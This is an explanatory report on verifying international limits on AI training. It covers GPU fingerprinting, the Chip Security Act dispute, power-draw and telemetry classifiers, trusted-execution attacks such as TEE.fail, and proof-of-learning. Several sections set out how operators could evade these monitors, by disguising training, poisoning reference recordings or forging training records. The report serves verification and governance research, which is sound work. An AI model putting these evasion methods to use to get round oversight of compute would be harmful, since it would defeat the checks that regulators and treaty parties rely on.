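If cheats can copy keys, the verifier could try to identify chips by something harder to copy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) uses the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) The paper's program makes many parts of the chip compete repeatedly to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which the parts reach the counter differs slightly from chip to chip, and the record of that order is the fingerprint.

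The verifier sends a number called a seed with each challenge. The seed determines which parts of the chip take part in each race and how long they wait before starting, so each seed produces a different fingerprint and a cheater can't reuse an old answer. Before a chip goes on sale, someone would have to record its fingerprints for many seeds. The verifier would later send one of these seeds that it hadn't used before, time the reply and compare the fingerprint with the one on record.

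Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as records and the other two as tests. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, accuracy rose to 100 percent, and the lower bound of the 95 percent confidence interval was 98.5 percent.

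This is promising, but the sample was only 24 chips, and telling a million apart would be much harder. The researchers don't yet know whether the fingerprints stay the same through years of use, temperature changes or transport to another site. They also say it would probably take several rounds of red teaming to establish that an adversary can't fake a chip's fingerprint by simulating the chip.

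Timing may be the harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and moving the chip 2,500 km adds only 25 milliseconds, less than 1 percent of that. A cheat could hide the whole move by making the program run 1 percent faster, perhaps by running the chip above its normal speed. Tee and Happel recognize this danger, but their experiment tested how well fingerprints identify chips, not whether the running time is steady enough to reveal a distance. The verifier can't solve this by timing a quick signature and checking the fingerprint separately, because a decoy with a copied key could provide the signature while the real chip provided the fingerprint.

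Recording the fingerprints would also take about 12 hours for each chip before it could be sold, assuming a new seed every day for five years (about 1,800 seeds) and eight runs per seed.

### The Chip Security Act and the backdoor dispute

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to make companies track the advanced chips they export or monitor inventories of them, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The act does not require timed pings, and inspections or statements from companies would also satisfy it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

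On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to approve the move, agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not yet done so by 4 December. The requirement may also take a while to take effect, because the version that Huizenga (2026) offered in the House in June starts with a Commerce Department assessment of which mechanisms would work.

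The chip industry has been inconsistent about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says that Nvidia's representatives responded in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, but Nvidia's own rollout makes Foster's account credible. Huang has also changed his position on smuggling. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but at the Senate hearing he conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

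Nvidia's other objection is commercial and harder to dismiss. Foreign customers who suspect that Washington can monitor or disable their chips may buy Huawei's chips instead, even though they are worse.

The Chinese government has voiced this suspicion. In the summer of 2025 its cyber regulator met with Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology" (Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied the claim, and later said of Fleet Intelligence that the data it receives is read-only and that its chips have no kill switch. A year later, when American lawmakers moved to add the act and two other chip bills to the defense bill, Beijing denounced the package as a threat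 to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The act's supporters say the fear of backdoors rests on a misunderstanding. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes doesn't ban them. It only prevents anyone from reading the act as requiring a mechanism such as a kill switch.

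A company can build a location check into a chip without building in a way to disable it. Tao Burga of IFP told Semiconductor Engineering that location checks don't really give hackers anything new to attack, whereas a remote shutdown could. Still, China's suspicion has some basis. The 2024 IAPS paper suggested that regulators might eventually lock or slow down chips in restricted places, and Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a license to operate advanced chips. A government that accepts location checks now can't be sure that a later software update won't add such controls.

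### When the owner of the chips is a state

Export control officials want to know that a chip is not in China. The treaty in the example lets China own any number of chips, so the United States instead wants to know whether they are in the data center China declared or in a different one. This could shrink the distance that matters from thousands of kilometers to ten. Moving a chip 10 km adds a tenth of a millisecond to the round trip over fiber, which a system with an accuracy of 32 km would miss. A landmark inside the declared building would remove most of the network noise, but the verifier would then need to know precisely how long the chip takes to sign. If the chip can sign a tenth of a millisecond faster than the verifier assumes, it could be 10 km away and still appear to be in the building.

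The landmarks would also be on the prover's territory. An American device in a Chinese data center would depend on Chinese electricity and cables, and Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect it of spying. American officials would feel the same about a Chinese device in Virginia. The organizations in the current proposals wouldn't be acceptable either, since Fleet Intelligence reports to an American company and an American agency would certify CSET's third party. Each state would probably want to run its own landmarks or build shared ones that both had inspected.

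Copied keys also become a bigger worry. A smuggler has to extract a key from every chip, which reduces the profit. A state preparing one secret training run would need about 8,000 keys and could pay whatever it cost to extract them. IAPS reasonably thought that location checks combined with a central chip register would make large-scale faking impractical for most attackers who are not states. A state whose companies make the chips might not have to extract anything, because the manufacturer could keep copies of the keys. This applies to both American and Chinese chips. Fingerprints might help, since a factory can't duplicate the random variations in its chips, but both states would have to be present when the fingerprints were recorded.

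Timing checks could still be useful between inspections. An inspector in a declared data center can count the chips and read their serial numbers, which is better evidence of their location than any ping, but only on the day of the visit. If daily challenges followed, a prover who wanted to move thousands of chips to another province would have to copy their keys first or explain why they had all stopped responding. Timing checks might also be easier to agree on for chips in third countries, where neither rival controls the buildings or the cables. They would not reveal what the chips are computing, so a chip could answer every challenge on time from the declared building while working on an undeclared training run.

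## Reporting what chips do from the hardware itself

AI chips already take readings of their own activity, such as how busy they are and how much power they draw. The proposals in this family would send such readings to the verifier in a form that the chips' owner can't alter. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, is a precedent. Its parties gave each other almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back, according to the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

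### What the hardware could report

The most direct proposal is a meter inside the chip that counts arithmetic operations. The chip signs the running total with its secret key, and the verifier adds up the totals from every declared chip. In the treaty example, a data center with 20,000 chips that runs nonstop for a month performs about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. A signed total that low would support the claim that no forbidden run started and finished there that month. But after five months, even a data center that complied with the treaty would pass the threshold, and the verifier couldn't tell from the total whether the operations went into one large model or into answering customers.

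To tell those apart, the verifier needs telemetry, the readings a machine sends out while it works. Software can read an Nvidia chip's power draw, temperature and memory use every second without slowing the chip down. These readings could support the claim that a chip only ran inference. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects them, but an operator who controls the software can falsify them.

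A job manifest is the operator's signed list of which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. The manifest alone doesn't prove that the list is accurate, but a verifier can use telemetry to check whether power and memory use fit the listed jobs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe the goal as "compute accounting", in which the data center shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation.

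They find another approach especially promising, and it requires no report from the chip. Operators would connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast cables inside each group and a very slow connection to everything outside. A model's answers to customers are mostly text and take up a few kilobytes each. Chips that train one model together have to exchange their adjustments to its weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, each exchange comes to about 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight. If the outside connection carries one megabyte per second, an answer gets out in a few thousandths of a second, but one exchange takes 19 hours. A group of 128 chips training alone would need about 60 years to reach the example threshold.

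This scheme doesn't require anyone to sign anything. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment, which could support the claim that no group of chips can take part in a larger training run. They might miss a hidden connection, but it would have to be fairly fast to be useful. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that moving the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model through a covert channel of 5 kilobits per second would take over three years.

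A bigger worry is that developers are getting better at training with little communication, which would force the limit lower. Scher and Thiergart were also considering the first and largest stage of training. In some later stages, a model learns by practicing on tasks, and much of the work is generating answers, so a slow connection would hinder training less.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine several of these functions. A secure processor next to each AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it exchanges data with. It could also compare a snapshot with the declared job and sign a statement that the two match, without showing the verifier the model. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less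 than two years and then add it to existing chips. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) wrote in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the tamper-resistant connections and attested monitoring software on which trustworthy chip readings depend "do not yet exist".

### How power draw can separate training from inference

When a model answers a question (inference), the calculation runs from input to output. In training, the program then works backward through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward part. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. The program then updates the weights, and the chip's power draw dips briefly because the chip is mostly waiting for its memory.

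In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results. They repeat this cycle about once a second, and the whole building's power draw rises and falls with it. Inference has no steady rhythm because customers' requests arrive irregularly.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a program could recognize these differences from a chip's built-in readings. They recorded nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work, such as cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of Nvidia chip. They then used labeled examples to fit a classifier, a program that sorts the recordings by type. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. Much of the readings'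 appeal is that they contain no weights or customer data.

The verifier can also measure a chip's activity from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million measurements a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it hadn't been trained on. The probe would belong to the verifier, so the operator's software can change the readings only by changing the work that the chip does.

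### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and refitting the classifier to recognize them. Their 20 families of disguise included slowing the chips down, imitating cryptocurrency mining, and mixing training with inference. The refitted classifier caught every disguise it had examples of. When they left one family at a time out of the examples to test it on new disguises, its accuracy still averaged 92 percent. But in the last round, the evader could study how the classifier worked, and detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

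Rahman and Tajdari call this last case a "disaster scenario for governance", as if a developer had infiltrated the regulator and stolen the classifier. Between rival states it would be fairly normal, since neither side would accept a detector that it couldn't inspect. So 43 to 87 percent is a better guide to what to expect under a treaty than 98 percent. The classifier did recognize at least 99.6 percent of disguised training on several chips at once, and a forbidden run would need thousands of chips. But those disguises were tested in the round before the evader could study the classifier.

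Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, testing each with a classifier fitted to the other three. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. In the fourth, the operator trained only a small add-on to an existing model and scattered the brief updates among long stretches of inference. Detection was between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the power dip during an update raised detection to at least 98 percent, but they wrote the rule for this particular disguise, so the result is little evidence that the method would detect a new one. Training an add-on also can't replace training a new model from scratch, which is what the example treaty covers.

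The four ways of disguising training cut its speed by 28 to 69 percent. At 69 percent, a cheater who could have finished in a year with 8,000 chips would need about 26,000 to finish in the same time. A state might still accept needing that many.

A meter on a building's main power supply would be easier to install and guard than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second and wrote a program to follow the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down. The program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise, which widely varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the program caught at least 87 percent of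 runs disguised this way, with one false alarm per thousand runs. Small training experiments suggested that this disguise would force the operator to use 93 to 267 percent more computation for the same result.

These numbers are encouraging, but they come from a model of a data center. Kimpson and colleagues mostly assumed that the equipment between the chips and the meter, including any energy storage, would leave the rhythm intact. Their program also detects any regular cycle of about the right speed, so other machines can cause false alarms.

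### Looking for anything undeclared

All these classifiers depend on examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a program only to recordings of work that the operator had declared, so that anything that didn't resemble those recordings would set off an alarm. With a current probe on one H200, the program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

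Nearly all of those 8.8 hours were idle time, and less than half an hour was inference, so nobody knows yet how often the monitor would raise false alarms in a busy data center. If each chip produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a site with 20,000 monitored chips would have about 2,300 false alarms an hour.

The method's other weak point is its reference recordings. Kimpson used one set to establish what declared work looks like and another to decide how unusual a reading must be to trigger an alarm. When the second set included a kind of honest work missing from the first, this threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so a verifier would have had no reason to suspect a fault. A cheat could raise the threshold on purpose. Slipping training into about 5 percent of the second set completely hid one of the disguised runs,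 but the monitor still caught undisguised training in more than 99 percent of windows, so testing it with ordinary training wouldn't have exposed the problem.

Someone therefore has to watch the operator while the reference is being recorded, and on more than one day, because checks against references from a single day flagged 29 percent of the same declared work on other days. Kimpson compares the reference to the template in warhead verification, which is a warhead that inspectors accept as genuine and compare the others with. The hard part is establishing that the template is genuine. An alarm also shows only that work was undeclared, and that work may not be training.

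As an alternative to witnessed references, Kimpson tried classifiers fitted elsewhere, using the two that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also flagged every recording of a model processing its users' prompts. The other flagged few of those recordings but missed the best-hidden run entirely. These errors are more worrying because the H200 and the probe came from the same laboratory in both studies. The experiments so far have also been small. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector.

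### How much work a power meter can miss

A verifier might give up on recognizing training and use the electricity meter to limit how much hidden work could have taken place. Every operation uses energy, so

hidden operations ≤ unexplained energy / energy per hidden operation.

The energy per operation depends on the chip's voltage, the precision of the numbers and even their values, all of which the operator controls. Suppose the declared work could legitimately use anywhere from 100 to 150 units of energy. A cheating operator could do it with 100 and use the other 50 for hidden work. If each hidden operation takes half as much energy as a declared one, the operator could run as many hidden operations as declared ones.

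In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. Real hardware may not be able to reach that limit, but they worked out a schedule that would hide at least 0.41 times the same capacity. If the verifier could also rerun the declared work at known chip settings and impose every other restriction they considered, the limit fell to 0.059 times that capacity.

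In the treaty example, a cheat who can use 41 percent of a data center with 20,000 chips has the equivalent of 8,200 chips, just enough to finish the forbidden run in a year. At 5.9 percent, the cheat has the equivalent of about 1,200 chips and needs more than six years. But 5.9 percent of a million declared chips is 59,000, and a cheat who could spread the run across all of the declared chips would finish in about seven weeks. A power meter could therefore protect a single site quite well if the verifier had enough other access, but it could not protect a whole country.

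### The Lucid Computing testbed

All these experiments tested one kind of measurement at a time. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to combine several kinds on working machines and pay a skilled team to try to defeat the measurements. A government-funded research institute that runs computer clusters for domestic users will host the testbed. Lucid will fit its equipment to two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, which will keep running real work.

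The system has to support claims about where the chips are, how they are used and which model they have loaded. The location claim rests on the hardware's identity and an audit of its location. To check how the chips are used, the system compares a signed job manifest with telemetry. The chips attest which model they have loaded from a trusted execution environment. A small separate chip starts before the rest of the server, checks the other components' software and signs the power readings. Network equipment limits traffic and records figures about it, but not its contents. Another device compares all this evidence with the manifest and issues a receipt linked to the previous ones.

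Lucid builds the system and fixes what breaks, while the host institute is in charge of the attacks. The institute writes the test plan, which Lucid can't review beforehand. It includes forged attestations, falsified power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. The two sides agree on rules for publication before testing starts, and the results are published even if the system fails. This is much better than a company testing its own product, because Lucid can't direct the attackers away from a weakness or hide an embarrassing result.

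The project has 18 months. It must fix every serious vulnerability that the attackers find, and the system must detect relocated chips and network traffic above approved limits. The system's estimate of computation from power draw must also be within 10 percent of H100 benchmarks. That target is less demanding than it sounds, because the operator of a benchmark isn't choosing settings to mislead the meter. The A100 results suggest that the error could be several times larger when an operator is trying to mislead it. Even a 10 percent error, if all of it favored the cheat, would leave room to hide the work of 2,000 chips in a data center of 20,000.

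Lucid states that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack", that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that the system can't detect anything on undeclared machines.

### When the operator can open the machine

Lucid's third claim depends on trusted execution environments, which are supposed to keep data safe even from a machine's owner. On current AI servers, the protected area extends from the main processor to the AI chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the processor encrypts its memory with keys that the owner's system software never has. A remote verifier checks signed statements from the processor and the AI chip together.

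In 2025 researchers published three attacks on this arrangement, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which all use a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two applied to an older generation of its server processors, and researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University then extended WireTap to newer ones. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 secondhand, and the attack's developers say a hobbyist could assemble it.

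They used it to extract the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, from machines whose security status was fully up to date. They could then run work on an AI chip outside the protected area and still pass Nvidia's attestation check. This is a serious problem for a treaty, because a server could attest to an approved model while running something else.

Intel responded that its protection is still not meant to cover physical attacks of this type. AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). A real fix would require changing the part of the processor that encrypts memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls it unrealistic to wait for that change. It notes that an older Intel design for consumer computers did resist such attacks, but that Intel discontinued it, partly because of its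 performance.

The manufacturers' position makes sense for ordinary customers, who can usually rely on a cloud company to keep strangers away from its servers. But under a treaty, the party with the motive to cheat owns the servers and employs the people who maintain them.

### Chips that neither rival trusts

Better protection against tampering would not show what the manufacturer put in the chip. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial supplier to resist foreign governments, let alone its own. Nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip came through its supply chain without sabotage, so Cankaya's design does not depend on trusting any foreign-made chip. Nuclear arms controllers have the same problem with the equipment they have developed for measuring warheads, because they have no accepted method of proving that an electronic system is free of hidden functions.

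The usual answer is to design the checks so that nobody has to prove that any one device is free of sabotage. Cankaya proposes having several very simple devices from different supply chains process the same data, so that a sabotaged one would give a different result from the others. Some sensors can be analog, with parts that both sides can take apart and understand. Cankaya doesn't expect seals and other tamper detection to stop a highly capable state on their own in the near future, if ever, and so also proposes cameras, sensors and perhaps vetted guards from diverse backgrounds. Guards would help especially against the 2025 attacks, which require installing a device in the server. Baker and colleagues also want cameras in data centers, partly to protect the verification equipment.

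The prover would also object to some of these layers. Gargiulo and Kulp mention research that used physical signals from computers to work out the structure of AI models and even their weights. A probe that takes ten million readings a second in a rival's data center could therefore be used to spy. But the verifier may not need such a fast probe. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, and the simulated building meter needed only two a second.

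If a chip uses the same key to sign its operation counter, its telemetry feed and a statement about the loaded model, anyone who steals the key can forge all three, so they are not independent evidence. A verifier's own meter on the power cable doesn't depend on that key, so even a rough meter adds more evidence than a fourth report signed with the same key.

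## Proving how a model was trained

A verifier could ask for evidence about the model itself instead of relying on reports from chips. A model's weights depend on the training data, the order of that data and the number of training steps, so a developer with good records should be able to show how the initial weights became the final ones. In the treaty example, the prover could use such records to show that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Computer scientists first worked on this problem to settle disputes over stolen models.

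### Proof-of-learning

Someone who steals a model has its final weights but not the history that led to them. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a protocol:

1. The trainer starts from random weights and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every so many steps. It also records which data it used in each step, a hash of that data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.
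2. The trainer encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date, so that nobody else can copy it and claim to have been first.
3. The verifier runs a statistical test on the first checkpoint to see whether the weights look random.
4. The verifier measures the distance between neighboring checkpoints and picks the few largest jumps in each pass through the data.
5. For each of these jumps, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps with the recorded data and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

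The record passes if, for every interval the verifier reruns,

distance between the rerun result and the recorded checkpoint ≤ tolerance.

The protocol allows a tolerance because repeating the same training steps doesn't give exactly the same weights. A chip adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that varies, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on that order. Jia and colleagues repeated the training of two small image classifiers with the same starting weights and data order. After one step, the rerun was off by about 0.1 percent of the distance between two independently trained models. After all 78,000 steps, the smaller classifier was off by about 95 percent of that distance. A verifier who reran the entire training would get a model that looked unrelated to the original, so the protocol compares short stretches. Software settings that force a fixed order of operations only halved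 the error for the smaller model and did not help the larger one.

Jia and colleagues claimed that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model honestly. They argued that a forger would have to work backward from the final weights, and that each backward step would take at least as much computation as a training step. They also tried several shortcuts, none of which worked, but they didn't prove that all others would fail.

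### How forgers beat it

Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, found a shortcut that avoids working backward. The forger draws random starting weights and arranges them to resemble the stolen model, putting the largest random number where the model has its largest weight, and so on. The rearranged numbers still pass the randomness test. The forger then invents checkpoints between the start and the stolen model, spaced so closely that neighbors differ by less than the tolerance.

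The forger also needs training data that keeps the verifier's rerun close to the invented checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues altered the training images, too slightly for people to see, until the model fitted them almost perfectly and a training step on them hardly moved the weights. The rerun then ends close to where it began, which is also close to the next invented checkpoint. On the smaller classifier, the most efficient version of the attack passed with about 1,000 forged steps and stayed faster than honest training up to about 6,000. The 1,000-step forgery therefore took roughly a sixth of the time of real training.

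All seven inventors of proof-of-learning then helped break it in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They first pointed out a flaw in the attack by Zhang and colleagues, which let the forger choose the gap between checkpoints. In practice, the verifier would set the gap. A long gap requires a loose tolerance, and when Fang's team cut both to a tenth on the harder of the two image tasks, the attack stopped working.

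Their own forgery is simpler and works with any gap between checkpoints. The forger draws a straight line from random weights to the stolen model, places checkpoints along it and declares a learning rate so small that no data could move the weights noticeably. The training data can be random. When the verifier reruns an interval, the weights barely move, but the next checkpoint is close enough that the result matches it within the tolerance. The forgery passed even when the verifier checked every interval. The forger does no training, and each interval takes at most about as much computation as running the model once. Honest training takes about three times that for every step, so with 100 steps between checkpoints, a forgery takes about 1/300 as much computation as honest training.

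A second forgery exploits the rule of checking only the largest jumps. The forger does a little genuine training at a high learning rate, which produces large jumps, and fakes the rest with smaller ones. A verifier who checks the five largest jumps in each pass then sees only genuine work.

Fang and colleagues found that shrinking the tolerance when the step is small caught every forgery known at the time. They still concluded that nobody can currently prove such a scheme secure. A proof would require a precise account of how hardware noise affects training and a way to choose a few intervals whose correctness guarantees that the rest are correct. It would also have to show that knowing the final weights doesn't help a forger find a valid path to them that takes little compute. Their experiments on this last point were somewhat reassuring, since none of the individual training images they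 tried moved a forger's model closer to the stolen one. They recommended making trainers commit to their data in advance and relying more on cryptography.

### What the breaks say about demonstrations

If only a scheme's designers have attacked it, their failure to break it is weak evidence that it is secure. Before the first successful attack appeared, proof-of-learning had working code, experiments on two models, a mathematical argument and a list of attacks that had failed. Yet a verifier who relied on it would have accepted forged records that took less than 1 percent as much work to produce as real training. The inventors were capable attackers and later found the worst forgery themselves, but only after outsiders had proved that forging was possible.

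Later designers also learned what to fix from the published attacks, which exploited a fixed tolerance, a predictable choice of intervals, and the freedom to pick starting weights and data. Newer schemes restrict some or all of these, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed attack-resistant proof-of-learning as unsolved.

A model thief claims to have done training that never happened, while a state cheating on a treaty would want to understate the training it did. If it secretly used 2 × 10^26 operations, it would want a record showing only 5 × 10^25. The straight-line forgery could work here too, because it needs only the final weights. Unlike a thief, the state knows the true training history and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training.

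### Snapshots and training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, describes a system designed to catch this kind of cheater. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a piece of the weights. At random moments, the chip's built-in software, called firmware, would pause the chip, save a snapshot of its weights and keep a hash of the snapshot. The moments have to be random because the prover could otherwise load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

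The prover also keeps a transcript of every run's data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the prover has to produce the transcript of a run that would have led to the hashed weights. The two sides check the transcript on a small, isolated group of chips that they both trust, so the verifier never sees the data or the model. One piece of the weights is enough for this check because a different run would be extremely unlikely to reproduce its millions of numbers.

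Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of at least twice the limit within 30 days of its end. If the limit is 1.27 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the example threshold, and each chip saves one snapshot every ten days on average, they would need to examine about 60 chips a year out of 100,000, or about 6,000 a year out of ten million. Smaller runs are much harder to catch. With a limit of 3 × 10^23 operations, about what it took to train GPT-3 in 2020, they would need to examine about 24,000 chips a year out of 100,000.

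These figures assume that the firmware works as intended and that a false transcript would fail verification. Shavit acknowledges that a chipmaker might help its government disable the snapshots. The firmware also cannot reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Nobody has built the system. Scher and Thiergart rate the snapshots' feasibility as medium and estimate that they are one to five years away.

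To make transcripts harder to fake, Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. Otherwise the prover could present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one stopped.

### Testing what the model remembers

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed ways to check a training transcript without rerunning much of it. They found that a language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. The effect is strongest at the next checkpoint and then fades. A verifier can therefore test each checkpoint on 1 percent of the text that supposedly came just before it. Fake checkpoints made by interpolating between two real models fail this test. If the prover switches to a different model partway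 through the transcript, the new model doesn't show the effect on the earlier text.

Choi and colleagues calculate the random seed from a hash of the entire dataset. The seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single character in the dataset changes both. This stops a prover from adjusting the data step by step to produce chosen weights.

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and tested published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. The new tests used 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, not counting reruns of suspicious segments. Their GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 operations, based on roughly six operations per weight for each word fragment. That is about 15 million times less than the example treaty threshold.

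The memory test can't detect extra data, because the verifier doesn't know what text to test for. Rerunning a segment that contains the extra data does expose it, even when undeclared computer code makes up only 5 percent of the data. If the prover adds data throughout the run, a few random reruns will probably catch it, and a large addition in one place leaves a suspicious jump in the weights. A modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. That is a serious weakness if the verifier is looking for a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a small amount of data can plant in a model. It matters less for a limit on computation, since hiding half of a training run, for example, would take much more than a modest addition to a few segments.

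Baker and colleagues describe a cruder trick, in which the "data" secretly contains the finished weights and the "training" code just copies them into the model, so the verifier has to inspect the code as well. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from its own attempts, is a harder problem. The prover can't commit to the data in advance because it doesn't exist yet, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't cover this kind of training. Under their protocol, the verifier also gets the data, code and weights, although they suggest running it on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

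### Removing the tolerance

If reruns matched exactly, there would be no tolerance for forgers to exploit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, produced exact matches across three models of Nvidia chip. The trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds them off after each operation, which removes most of the differences between chips. When a result lies so close to a rounding boundary that one chip would round up and another down, the trainer logs the direction and the auditor copies it.

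The weights then come out identical, so the prover and auditor can compare short hashes instead of whole checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they search the earlier ones for the first step where the two runs disagree. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on the full training of an image model with 23 million weights and on further training of a 117-million-weight GPT-2. They calculate that proof-of-learning would need over 140 times as much storage as their method to compare weights at every step. But their auditor repeats the entire run, which would be far too expensive for a routine check on the largest models. The auditor also needs the prover's data and settings.

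### The largest demonstration so far

A model with 2.02 billion weights appears to be the largest in any demonstration that covers the training process itself. Liu and Sharma (2026) trained it in *Training Witnesses* to test a system meant to help machine-learning researchers trust each other's results. With the system, training took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

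After every training step, their software calculates a fingerprint of the weights by combining them in fixed, randomly chosen ways and hashing the result. It adds the fingerprint and a hash of that step's data to a signed chain. The fingerprint at the end of one step has to match the one at the start of the next, which makes it hard to slip in a change between them. A change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to alter many weights at once. The software also replays randomly chosen steps to check that they follow the declared training method.

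The fingerprints and random replays address weaknesses that earlier forgers exploited, and the overhead is low enough for practical use. That low overhead depends on a small program that signs the chain, and the problem for a treaty is that it runs on the trainer's own machine. The program's code is scrambled, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate it, extract it or alter it undetected. That may be reasonable for a researcher competing for a place on a leaderboard, but a state could have its intelligence service work on the code for months. Liu and Sharma's mathematical proofs assume a cryptographic method of attestation instead of the scrambled program, which they substituted to gain speed. They tested the system against some attacks, but it appeared only in September, so outsiders have had little time to attack it.

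### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the trainer's software or to trust an auditor with the data. The prover commits to the data and the weights, expresses the arithmetic of training as a huge set of equations, and proves that they all hold, so the verifier doesn't have to rerun the training.

The obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. Kaizen, a system designed for this purpose, is 24 times faster than general-purpose methods. It still takes 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier called VGG-11, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025). Srivastava and colleagues put it at 22 minutes for a step on 16 images. Even at 15 minutes a step, proving a run of 78,000 steps, the length of the runs in the original proof-of-learning experiments, would take more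 than two years.

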